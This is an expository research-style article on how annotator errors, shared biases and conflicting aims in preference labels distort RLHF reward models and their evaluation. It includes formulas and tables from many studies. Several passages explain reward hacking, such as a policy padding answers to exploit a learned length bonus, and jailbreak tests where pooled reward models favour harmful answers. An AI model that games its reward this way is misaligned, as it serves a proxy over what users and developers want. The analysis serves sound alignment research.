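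The Skywork team did not hire specialists because it considered them too expensive. It found that people without training in the field could not judge some pairs, and regarded language models with search tools as the only practical alternative. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. This kept the labels consistent but gave the reward model less data on the questions where people need an expert.

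### Selecting people who think like the designers

Every practice that raises agreement with a standard also favours the views of whoever set it. Coyne argues that selecting annotators for agreement with the designers makes sense only if the annotators' job is to apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Ouyang and colleagues said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. If annotators are supposed to report what a wider community thinks, dismissing those who disagree with the designers removes some of the information the company is paying for.

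Coyne also finds pipelines that mix the two purposes. OpenAI selected people who would reproduce its researchers' rankings, but it also asked them which groups' sensitivities they understood, which treats them as having knowledge the researchers lacked. Anthropic let annotators interpret harm for themselves but discussed hard cases with them in a shared channel, which may have moved their views closer to the company's. Coyne examines whether the designs are coherent and doesn't measure how much screening changes what a model learns.

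Two results from InstructGPT suggest that the effect on ordinary requests was small. The unscreened annotators preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened ones did. The researchers also divided the screened team into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by people in the four training groups and 70% of those made by people in the remaining group.

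Neither result fully answers the objection. People who would disagree about which of two good answers is better could still agree that a model is much better than GPT-3. The unscreened annotators came from the same suppliers, and all five groups in the second test had passed the same screening, so neither test could have revealed a viewpoint missing from the whole pool. A pool can be narrow. Of the 21 annotators who answered the summarisation project's survey, three-quarters were American or Filipino and none was 60 or older.

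The objection is weakest where a question has a checkable answer. Someone who knows that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure will agree with the pharmacist about that fact whatever they think of long answers, so a test on facts selects for knowledge. Companies could screen annotators only on facts and leave out questions that select for taste, such as whether the warning is worth an extra paragraph, but the two are hard to separate when a single choice between two answers depends on both.

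Detailed guidelines can have the same effect as screening, even though they exclude no one. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators followed a prepared guideline for each pair instead of giving their own preference, and that this may miss the preferences of minorities. Some of the agreement on subjective pairs may therefore come only from annotators following the same instructions.

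Coyne suggests that vague instructions may also partly explain why agreement is often low. OpenAI told its annotators to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but he points out that they could not tell whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own. A company that wants its policy applied can ask which answer fits the policy best, and one that wants to know about public opinion can ask what most people would find offensive. With either question, annotators would know whose standard to apply, which would probably reduce accidental disagreement.

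## How annotator errors and disagreement change the learned reward

Even a well-managed team leaves errors and disagreements in its labels, and a standard reward model trains on them without correcting them. The effect depends on their pattern. Random flips mostly weaken the reward model's scores, while a bias that annotators share can train the policy toward the wrong behavior. When annotators have different aims, pooling their labels can rank one answer highest even though most of them prefer another.

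### Random flips

Suppose careful annotators would prefer answer A to answer B with probability $P$, and each label then has a chance $\varepsilon$ of ending up on the wrong side. A recorded label favours A if the annotator chose A and the label survived, or if the annotator chose B and the label flipped:

$$P' = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = (1-2\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon$$

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) starts from this formula and lets $\varepsilon$ vary from pair to pair. The formula also covers carelessness. In the pay model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, careless annotators are wrong half the time, so $\varepsilon$ is half the share of careless labels. The Atari researchers' allowance for 10% random answers is therefore equivalent to a flip rate of 5%.

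The Bradley-Terry model converts a probability $P$ into a reward gap of $\log(P/(1-P))$. The table shows how flipped labels change this gap for two pairs of answers, one on which careful annotators split 90/10 and one on which they split 99/1. The last column gives the number of labels needed to tell which of two close answers is better, relative to the number needed with clean labels.

| Flip rate | 90% becomes | Gap | 99% becomes | Gap | Labels needed |
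|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.20 | 99% | 4.60 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 1.52 | 89.2% | 2.11 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 74% | 1.05 | 79.4% | 1.35 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 66% | 0.66 | 69.6% | 0.83 | 6 times |
| 0.4 | 58% | 0.32 | 59.8% | 0.40 | 25 times |

The better answer still gets the higher score as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, but the gaps between scores shrink, and large gaps shrink most. At a flip rate of 0.1, no answer can be preferred in more than 90% of its labels, so no gap can exceed 2.20. The reward model then scores an answer that nearly everyone rejects only a little lower than one that most people reject.

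The last column follows from the formula. Flips multiply the distance between $P$ and one half by $1-2\varepsilon$, while sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so keeping the same certainty takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels. This multiple is small at first and climbs steeply as $\varepsilon$ approaches one half.

These gaps apply to a pair considered alone. Suppose there are three answers, each 2.20 better than the next, so that the best beats the worst by 4.39. With a flip rate of 0.1, the labels imply gaps of 1.52 between neighbours and 2.09 between best and worst. No single set of scores can match all three gaps, because the two between neighbours add up to 3.04. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted gaps are 1.28 between neighbours and 2.56 between best and worst, both 42% smaller than the true gaps.

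A smaller reward scale changes the policy even when the reward model ranks responses correctly. If every reward difference shrinks by 42%, the penalty for moving away from the supervised model becomes about 1.7 times as large relative to the reward, and the policy improves less. Developers can correct for this fairly easily by reducing the penalty.

Annotators may also slightly misjudge each answer's quality before choosing, rather than reverse a choice they have already made. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if these errors are independent, average out to zero and follow the same distribution for every answer, the learned reward still ranks answers by their average value. The proof doesn't cover a team whose judgements vary more on long technical answers than on short ones.

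### A shared taste for length

Suppose instead that annotators make no random errors, but judge each answer by its quality plus 0.5 for each paragraph. A one-paragraph answer of quality 3 scores 3.5, and an eight-paragraph answer of quality 1 scores 5. The annotators therefore prefer the longer answer, although the designers care only about quality.

Such a pair would rarely turn up in ordinary data. If answer quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and length varies independently with a standard deviation of half a paragraph, the taste for length reverses only about 8% of pairs, nearly all of them close in quality. An expert who checked these labels would agree with about 92% of them. Nobody would suspect a problem from 92% agreement, since the researchers in the summarisation project agreed with each other on only 73% of pairs.

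Using the reward model to pick the best of many ordinary answers would also do little harm, because its choices would achieve about 97% of the quality gain that a perfect judge's would. But reinforcement learning isn't limited to ordinary answers. Adding seven paragraphs raises the policy's reward by 3.5 points. To gain as much from quality alone, the policy would have to write an answer so good that it occurs only about once in 4,300 ordinary attempts. Padding is much easier, so the policy increasingly pads its answers. The penalty for moving away from the supervised model slows this change, but it also slows real improvement.

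More labels from the same annotators would only estimate the 0.5 more precisely. Labelling the policy's new answers might not help either. The frozen Atari reward models overrated behaviour that was rare in their training data, and continued labelling normally corrected this because the annotators recognised bad play. But annotators who prefer long answers would keep choosing the padded ones. To expose the problem, someone without that preference has to compare short, good answers with long, poor ones.

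*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) lists length, phrasing patterns and stylistic quirks among the superficial cues that reward models overweight and policies can easily exploit. It attributes the problem partly to annotators and partly to neural networks' tendency to learn shortcuts. If better answers in the training data happen to be longer, a reward model can learn to reward length even if the annotators didn't care about it.

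Annotators may not all prefer longer responses, since length was the most common source of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found. An average bonus of 0.5 per paragraph could come from every annotator giving a bonus of 0.5, or from half giving 1 and the other half giving none.

### One score for people who want different things

The ibuprofen question from earlier can show what happens when a reward model pools such people. Suppose annotators compare three answers:

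- x, a bare yes
- y, a yes with a one-sentence warning
- z, a full page of cautions

Sixty per cent of the annotators want brevity and rank x over y over z. The other 40 per cent want a warning and rank y over z over x. Everyone labels according to their own ranking, so no label is a mistake.

Sixty per cent of annotators then choose x over y, 60% choose x over z, and all of them choose y over z. Each answer's shares against the other two add up to 1.4 for y (0.4 + 1.0), 1.2 for x (0.6 + 0.6) and 0.4 for z (0.4 + 0). If each pair appears equally often, the fitted reward puts y first, about 0.3 above x, and x 1.24 above z.

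| Comparison | Share of annotators | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| x over y | 60% | 42% |
| x over z | 60% | 78% |
| y over z | 100% | 82% |

A policy trained on this reward model learns to give answer y, although 60% of the annotators prefer x to y. Collecting more labels would not change the result, because these figures are already for the case of unlimited data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this holds generally. Pooled preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, each answer's predicted wins match its observed wins, apart from a small adjustment if the loss penalizes large scores. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating every opponent,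 so the order of the scores must match the order of the wins. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

Adding random flips to the disagreement would not change the order. At a flip rate of 0.1, the win shares become 1.32, 1.16 and 0.52.

It is debatable whether y is the wrong winner. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% rank x last, so a designer might welcome the compromise. It is harder to defend how much the winner depends on which comparisons the developers happen to collect. Without z, which nobody ranks first, x would beat y. If z stays but annotators compare x with y twice as often as each of the other pairs, x and y tie, and if they compare x with y even more often, x wins. Real datasets rarely have equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, because they contain whatever pairs the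 policy produced.

Merging each pair's labels by majority vote would leave only labels that rank x above y, as if all the annotators had agreed.

Borda counts also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If just over a third of the people who prefer x claimed to like z better than y, answer y would lose enough comparisons with z for x to rank first.

Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American universities. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information annoys each of the 80% who don't need it by one unit and benefits each of the rest by 20 units. Including it produces an average net benefit of 3.2 units per person, but four in five labels favour leaving it out, so the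 reward model learns to score answers without it 1.39 higher. No method that uses only such choices can always recover the average benefit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of pooling real labels, using two batches of comparisons collected by Anthropic. Annotators judged which answer was more helpful in one batch and which was less harmful in the other. The researchers trained a standard reward model on each batch and another on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

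| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful answer to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness | 4% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 68% |

The two batches of annotators had different instructions, but the reward model trained on their pooled labels had no information about which instructions each label followed. It learned a compromise between the two aims and scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of the jailbreaks.

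The researchers also trained reward models that predict a range of possible scores for each answer. The answers explained 0.53 of the variation in the pooled data, down from 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, so the researchers could detect the conflict without knowing which batch a label came from. With another version of the model, scoring each answer by the bottom of its predicted range cut the jailbreak figure to 13% and gave 66% accuracy on helpfulness.

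### What a small reward gap can mean

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han et al., 2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the reward gap between two responses, which makes firmly divided annotators look like indifferent ones.

In practice, reward models often don't shrink the gap between two answers' scores much when annotators disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on merged scores from HelpSteer2, whose annotators rated answers from 1 to 5. Its predicted scores differed by 1.57 points on average where annotators agreed which answer was better, and by 1.22 where they disagreed. The difference was 1.34 where some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, so the model favored one answer more strongly in the most divided pairs than in other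 disputed ones. Training on each annotator's score separately did not solve the problem.

One likely reason is that each pair appears only a few times in the data, so the reward model has to predict from the text which pairs people will disagree on. The standard loss does not directly train it to detect signs of controversy, such as an ambiguous question.

A reward model can instead give each answer an average score and a spread. Fang and colleagues showed that comparisons alone don't determine these numbers, since doubling every average and every spread leaves the predictions unchanged. They address this by giving some answers a rough absolute label, such as good, normal or bad.

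### Following random flips to the policy

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran the best-known experiment on label noise in language models, in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For each task, they trained a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. A much smaller language model wrote pairs of answers, and a synthetic annotator picked the better answer in each pair, making errors in 5% to 50% of cases. They then trained the small model on these labels by direct preference optimisation and counted how often its new answers beat its old ones.

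The experiment used three kinds of synthetic annotator. One flipped labels at random, one followed the Bradley-Terry model and so erred mostly on close pairs, and one judged by a reward with random noise added. At the same error rate, all three did about the same damage. None of them favoured any particular kind of answer, so the experiment tests only random error, not shared biases or differences of aim.

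When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This roughly matches the flip formula. For a close pair and a fixed number of labels, labels with a 30% flip rate carry as much information as 16% as many clean labels. That figure falls to 4% at a flip rate of 40% and 1% at 45%. With 45% of labels wrong, the trained model still beat its old version more than half the time, but at 50% it did slightly worse than before training.

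The paper's abstract includes only the steep end of this curve, where a ten-point increase in noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. Xu and colleagues repeat the figure without saying where it applies. A project with 15% random error would probably see a much smaller drop.

Gao and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the harm from label errors. A stronger penalty for departing from the supervised model did not generally help, and dropout, which randomly deactivates parts of the network during training, made the results worse. Discarding pairs with close scores helped when most errors were in those pairs, even when it removed more than half the data, but it did not help when labels were equally likely to be flipped in every pair. The test favored this method because the researchers measured closeness with the reward model they had treated as the truth, which a real project wouldn't have.

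A more recent experiment found a similar tolerance in reward models themselves. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes training reward models on HelpSteer2 after replacing some labels with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84% with the original labels to 76% when half were random, and to 53% when all were. If each label were a choice between two answers, making half of them random would give a flip rate of only 0.25, which is on the gentle part of the curve. HelpSteer2's labels are graded, so this conversion is approximate.

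Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, also studied how flipped labels affect the policy. Their training method sets aside labels that conflict with those of similar answers. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, with flips in the training labels, it reduced the reward model's squared error from 0.089 to 0.057. They then trained policies using the reward models made with and without the method, and a language model judged the policies on three safety tests.

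| Policy and safety test | Standard reward model | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 0.727 | 0.745 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FFT | 0.217 | 0.268 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DAN | 0.658 | 0.684 |
| LLaMA2-7B, HarmBench | 0.953 | 0.965 |
| LLaMA2-7B, FFT | 0.784 | 0.820 |
| LLaMA2-7B, DAN | 0.782 | 0.795 |

The reward model's error fell by over a third, but the policies improved by only one to five points. No policy was trained on unflipped labels, so the results don't show how much harm the flips did. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that the filter could miss errors that resemble a consistent pattern. If annotators share a preference for longer answers, their labels on similar answers all agree, and the filter has nothing to remove.

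Random errors seem to do more harm when a policy is trained directly on the labels, without a reward model. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines training in which a program checks a language model's answers against reference solutions, some of which the researchers had made wrong. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong solutions rose, and 20% to 30% was enough for a measurable loss. At 50%, methods designed to resist noise still scored 3 to 7 percentage points below ordinary training on correct solutions. In this setup, a wrong solution rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up. The solutions are not preference labels, but the contrast suggests that one advantage of a reward model is that it can average out mistakes across many similar pairs.

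### Reversals that follow a pattern

Xu and colleagues criticise earlier research for assuming that every label has the same chance of being flipped. In their own experiments, a program calculated a flip probability for each pair from features such as the answers' length and how predictable their wording was. It then reversed every label whose probability exceeded 80%, so certain kinds of pair, such as pairs of long answers, had all their labels reversed.

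These errors resemble those of an annotation team that prefers the worse answer on one type of question. More labels of the same kind would repeat them, as with a shared taste for length, but they don't favour longer answers as such.

The researchers trained a small language model, Pythia-1B, on the corrupted labels by direct preference optimisation and tested it on correct ones. They used two datasets, UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored the answers, and HH_Golden, in which the good and bad answers come from different sources and are easy to tell apart. On HH_Golden, the model's accuracy on clean data was 98.9%. If it had learned the reversed labels as thoroughly as the correct ones, its accuracy with 40% of labels reversed would have been 0.6 × 98.9 + 0.4 × 1.1, or 59.8%. The table compares such predictions with the measured results.

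| Labels reversed | HH_Golden: measured | HH_Golden: predicted | UltraFeedback: measured | UltraFeedback: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | | 68.2% | |
| 10% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 61.8% | 64.6% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 58.6% | 60.9% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 69.6% | 55.4% | 57.3% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 59.8% | 51.9% | 53.6% |

The predictions are never off by more than five points. The small model apparently learned most of the reversals, whereas random flips would largely have cancelled out. The study did not test random flips at the same rates, so this comparison relies on the theory and on other experiments. A larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, was less affected, with 65% accuracy on UltraFeedback when 40% of labels were reversed. Training methods that estimate each label's chance of being wrong can recover much of the lost accuracy.

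These accuracy figures were a poor guide to the quality of the models' writing. After training on HH_Golden with 10% of labels reversed, the small model still picked the right answer 93.5% of the time. Yet its answers beat those of its starting version in only 34% of comparisons judged by a language model, down from 87% after training on clean labels. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels reversed, its accuracy was barely above chance, but it won 64% of comparisons.

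Some real labels from robotics also look more systematic than random. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the true reward 60% and 55% of the time in two datasets of a robot hand manipulating a pen. Random labels would contradict it 50% of the time. With enough labels at these rates, a reward model would learn to prefer the behaviour that the true reward penalises.

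The researchers treat the contradictions as noise. They added synthetic noise to the labels for a simulated four-legged robot, and every method performed worse as the noise approached 50%. Random flips can explain labels that carry almost no information, but a rate of 60% suggests that people were judging by something other than the programmed reward, unless it arose by chance in a small sample. They may have preferred smoother movements, for example, as the volunteers who watched simulated robots in an earlier study seemed to.

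### What a measured noise rate includes

Researchers know the rate and pattern of noise they inject, but in existing datasets they have to estimate both, and their estimates vary widely. Pan and colleagues ran five preference datasets through Cleanlab, which flags labels that look wrong given the rest of the data.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
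| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so some of its flagged labels may come from the conflict between the two aims. The dataset contains about 161,000 training pairs, but Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples, which suggests that they counted each answer separately. That could also inflate the figure for flagged labels, because annotators judged each answer only against the other in its pair. A decent answer that lost to an excellent one could look mislabelled although nobody made a mistake.

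In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) instead checked whether the answer marked as better in each pair also scored higher under an existing reward model. In four of the five datasets they examined, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, this was true for only 70% to 80% of pairs. By this measure, 20% to 30% of the labels in those two datasets are suspect, compared with the 4% to 6% that Cleanlab flagged.

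Much of the difference probably comes from close pairs. When two answers are both clearly good, neither label looks wrong on its own, but the order of the answers is almost arbitrary. Labels in a dataset of programming problems matched the reward model more often, perhaps because errors and missing features are easier to see in code. The reward model can also be wrong. If it favours long answers, an annotator's correct choice of a short one will look like a mistake.

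Djuhera and colleagues then built a cleaner collection from all five datasets, keeping pairs with good prompts, useful task types and a convincing difference in reward. It was 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and models trained on it scored higher on key tests. The researchers changed several things at once, so the gain doesn't measure the harm from wrong labels alone. Their filter removes any label the reward model disagrees with, whether it was a careless mistake or a deliberate minority choice.

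## Testing a reward model when annotators supply the test labels

Developers usually test a reward model on preference labels that they kept out of its training. They report its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the annotator preferred. Training and test labels normally come from a random split of one collection, so the same people labeled both under the same instructions. Accuracy then measures how well the reward model predicts those annotators' preferences. Random errors in the test labels make a good reward model look worse than it is. Errors that the annotators share can make a bad reward model look better than it is, because it can learn them from the training labels and match them in the test labels.

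### How wrong test labels lower the score

Let $a$ be the reward model's true accuracy, meaning how often it ranks a pair as the target reward would, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test labels that are wrong. The reward model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, because two wrong choices between two answers are the same choice. If the errors are independent, the observed accuracy is

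$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon$$

This has the same form as the flip formula for training labels. With $a = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the score is 0.675 + 0.025, or 0.70. Even a perfect reward model would score only 0.75.

An error rate of 25% is plausible. Djuhera and colleagues found that an independent reward model contradicted 20% to 30% of the recorded preferences in four public datasets, although some of those contradictions were probably the model's mistakes.

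Wrong labels also shrink the difference in measured accuracy between two reward models to $1-2\varepsilon$ times its true size. If $\varepsilon = 0.25$, models with true accuracies of 85% and 90% would score 67.5% and 70%, and a developer would need about four times as many test pairs to tell them apart as with clean labels.

A developer who knows $\varepsilon$ can recover the true accuracy by turning the formula round:

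$$a = \frac{\text{observed accuracy} - \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

InstructGPT's reward models, for example, predicted 72% of annotators' choices, and the annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time. If each annotator independently gave the settled answer 84% of the time, the reward models' accuracy against the settled answers was about 82%. But this correction depends heavily on the error rate. An observed score of 70% implies a true accuracy of 83% if 20% of the labels are wrong, and 100% if 30% are.

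The formula also fails if the annotators and the reward model tend to make mistakes on the same pairs. For example, half the pairs in a test might be easy, with 5% of labels wrong and a reward model that is always right. The other half might be close, with 45% of labels wrong and a reward model that is right 80% of the time. Overall, the reward model is still right on 90% of pairs and 25% of labels are still wrong, but the observed accuracy is 74%, not the 70% the formula gives. A perfect reward model would score 75%, so correcting all of this model's mistakes would raise its score by only one percentage point.

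### How shared errors raise the score

The annotators in an earlier example judged each answer by its quality plus a bonus of 0.5 per paragraph, which reversed the ranking in about 8% of ordinary pairs. One reward model might learn to judge exactly as they do, including the bonus, and another might learn to judge quality alone.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the annotators' labels | Accuracy on an expert's labels |
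|---|---|---|
| Learned quality and the length bonus | 100% | 92% |
| Learned quality only | 92% | 100% |

A developer who tests on the annotators' labels will choose the first model, which will train a policy to pad its answers. Doubling the test size would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

Another weakness of a random split is that the test answers resemble the training answers. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model for Meta's AI characters on labels collected up to September 2024. It was 72.5% accurate on that month's batch of recorded conversations, but only 56% to 58% accurate on the next three batches. On live conversations between annotators and characters, its accuracy fell from 61% to between 50% and 51%, which is no better than guessing. The annotation guidelines had hardly changed, and they attribute the drop to changes in the data. A developer who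 saw only the first score would not know how soon the reward model needed new labels.

### One label or three

Nie and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the effect of noisy labels on training from their effect on testing. They took pairs of replies from user conversations, had three annotators judge each pair independently, and made three training sets from the judgements. The first contained only pairs on which all three annotators agreed. The second contained every label, including contradictory labels for the same pair. The third contained every pair once, with a label drawn at random from the three.

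They trained two kinds of reward model. A pointwise model scores each reply separately, as in the standard method, while a pairwise model reads both replies together and picks one. They then tested both kinds on two sets of held-out pairs, one with a single random label per pair and one containing only unanimous pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training labels | Pointwise: single-label test | Pointwise: unanimous test | Pairwise: single-label test | Pairwise: unanimous test |
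|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on these labels | 59.0 | 66.8 | 59.1 | 67.1 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0 | 70.9 | 60.6 | 72.9 |
| All labels | 58.9 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 72.1 |
| One random label per pair | 60.2 | 71.0 | 60.7 | 72.5 |

Training raised accuracy by 3.8 to 5.8 points on the unanimous test, but on the single-label test the change ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 2.4. A team with only the single-label test might have concluded that its new labels barely helped. The formula predicts much of this difference, since a label error rate of 25% would halve every gain. The pointwise models gained less than half as much on the single-label test as on the unanimous one. This may be due to chance, or the pairs that divide annotators may also be harder for a reward model.

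The choice of training labels made little difference. Training only on unanimous pairs means paying for three labels per pair and discarding the pairs annotators disagreed on, yet it never scored more than 0.4 points higher on the unanimous test than training on one random label per pair. Nie and colleagues conclude that single labels are good enough for training, but that a test needs several per pair.

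Requiring unanimity works well against random error. If each annotator independently gives the wrong label 25% of the time, three of them agree on 44% of pairs, and only 3.6% of those unanimous labels are wrong. But it doesn't remove errors that annotators share. In the ibuprofen example, nine annotators in ten didn't know about the risk. Three annotators would all choose the wrong answer 73% of the time, and a unanimity rule would keep that label while discarding nearly every pair on which someone knew about the risk. The unanimous test also leaves out pairs on which annotators disagree because their aims differ, so a high score doesn't show how the reward model treats contested pairs.

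The researchers had annotators judge how engaging a reply was, which is subjective. They also caution that tasks requiring factual precision may still need stricter agreement among the training labels.

### A small test set from an expert

The direct way to find shared errors is to have an expert label some test pairs. Two hundred labels would measure an accuracy of 90% to within about four points, which is enough to detect a large bias but not to choose between two similar reward models.

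For that choice, expert labels are more useful on the pairs that the two models rank differently, because every other pair adds equally to both scores. In the length example, the models differ on only 8% of pairs. On all of these, the annotators' labels favour the model that rewards length, and the expert's labels favour the other model. A few dozen expert labels on those pairs would be enough to choose between the models, whereas 200 randomly chosen pairs would include only about 16 of them.

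Experts make labelling errors too. The summarisation researchers disagreed with each other on 27% of pairs, so close pairs may need several experts or a discussion.

An expert can also write reference answers for a language model to label against, as in the legal test described earlier. Franzone and colleagues had three other language models repeat the labelling, and the same answer was preferred in 95% of the test pairs. This agreement suggests that random error is low, but language models can share a misreading of a statute, just as people can share a preference for longer answers. With 156 test pairs, scores near 50% also have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

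Franzone and colleagues also found a bias in the scoring. When a language model serves as its own reward model, researchers often score an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its words. Each extra word lowers the total, so this method favours short answers. If the better answers in a test are consistently shorter or longer, the test partly measures this length bias. They therefore used the average log-probability per word-piece on their legal test.

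### Questions with checkable answers

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) avoided preference labels in *RewardBench 2* because they considered such labels too subjective to serve as a target. Their test has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which came from real conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in other tests. For most prompts, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one right answer among four, so guessing is right 25% of the time.

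| Subject | Prompts | How the researchers established which answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models judged each answer separately and had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Mathematics | 183 | A majority vote proposed the right answer, and the researchers checked every item |
| Safety | 450 | Language models applied written criteria, and the researchers checked every item |
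| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers responded to a deliberately altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers compiled and checked sets of right and wrong answers |

The ties are questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model gets credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers larger than the differences among the right ones. Ordinary pairwise accuracy does not measure the size of these gaps.

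The best reward model in the 2025 results, from the Skywork project, averaged 84% but scored only 66% on precise instructions. These scores depend much less on annotators' tastes than preference-test scores do. Some answers are still less certain than others, because two language models might both accept the same false statement, while a program can count letters reliably. The test also can't measure much of what people disagree about, such as whether the ibuprofen warning deserves an extra paragraph.

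In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compared a test labelled by human votes with one labelled by automatic checks. The first used 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed language models. The second used 2,555 questions in mathematics, science, programming and similar subjects, with 32 answers to each from the same language model, all checked automatically. The wrong answers were the model's own mistakes rather than errors planted by the researchers, so they resemble those a reward model has to score during training.

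The researchers then used nine reward models to train nine policies from the same starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, each reward model's top-ranked answer was labelled the better one, and an answer from a random place in its ranking was labelled the worse. The researchers trained a policy on each set of pairs by direct preference optimisation and put all nine on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

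The best policy would beat the worst in about 56% of votes. Four of the nine policies finished slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error. Accuracy on the users' votes predicted the final ranking best, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on the checkable questions predicted it less well, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the result among these strong reward models.

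Chatbot Arena users both supplied the test labels and judged the policies, so this result is weaker evidence for preference labels than it looks. If the users like long or heavily formatted answers, a reward model that scores such answers highly will do well on both. When the researchers adjusted the final ranking for style, the users' votes predicted it slightly less well, while the checkable questions did as well as before. The correlation is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, because there were only nine policies. The researchers had also compared many measures before singling out the best.

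### How well accuracy predicts the policy

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied the question without human judges. They trained ten reward models on copies of one dataset, each with a different share of its labels randomly flipped. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as flawed versions of it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the flawed model's accuracy and how much of the possible improvement a policy lost by following it.

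They used the reward models for best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Higher accuracy was associated with better results in both methods, but less strongly in PPO, and reward models of similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies.

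Malik and colleagues found a sharper contrast between picking the best answer and training with PPO. Across 113 reward models, scores on their test closely tracked results when each model picked the best of 16 answers to mathematics, programming and other questions. They also used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. The lowest-scoring reward models produced weaker policies, but those scoring about 50% to 68% on the test produced almost equally good ones, provided the reward model suited the policy. Performance fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even if the reward model was among the best on the test.

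*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) even reports a negative correlation in one experiment. The table compares the four studies.

| Study | Source of the test labels | Use of the reward model | Correlation of accuracy with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Another reward model | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | Another reward model | PPO | 0.61 |
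| Frick and colleagues | Chatbot Arena users | Direct preference optimisation | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | Mostly checked answers | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| Razin and colleagues | Another reward model | One pass of reinforcement learning | −0.40 |

Wen and colleagues report rank correlations, so their figures are not exactly comparable with the others. Predictions are weaker where users want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO using its own test of personalised reward models, and no more than 0.14 using two alternative tests.

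Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should imply in a simple case, where the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise and both follow bell curves. Let $d$ be the true reward's share of the total variance. On average, picking an answer whose learned reward is one unit higher gains $d$ units of true reward. Their equations reduce to

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}$$

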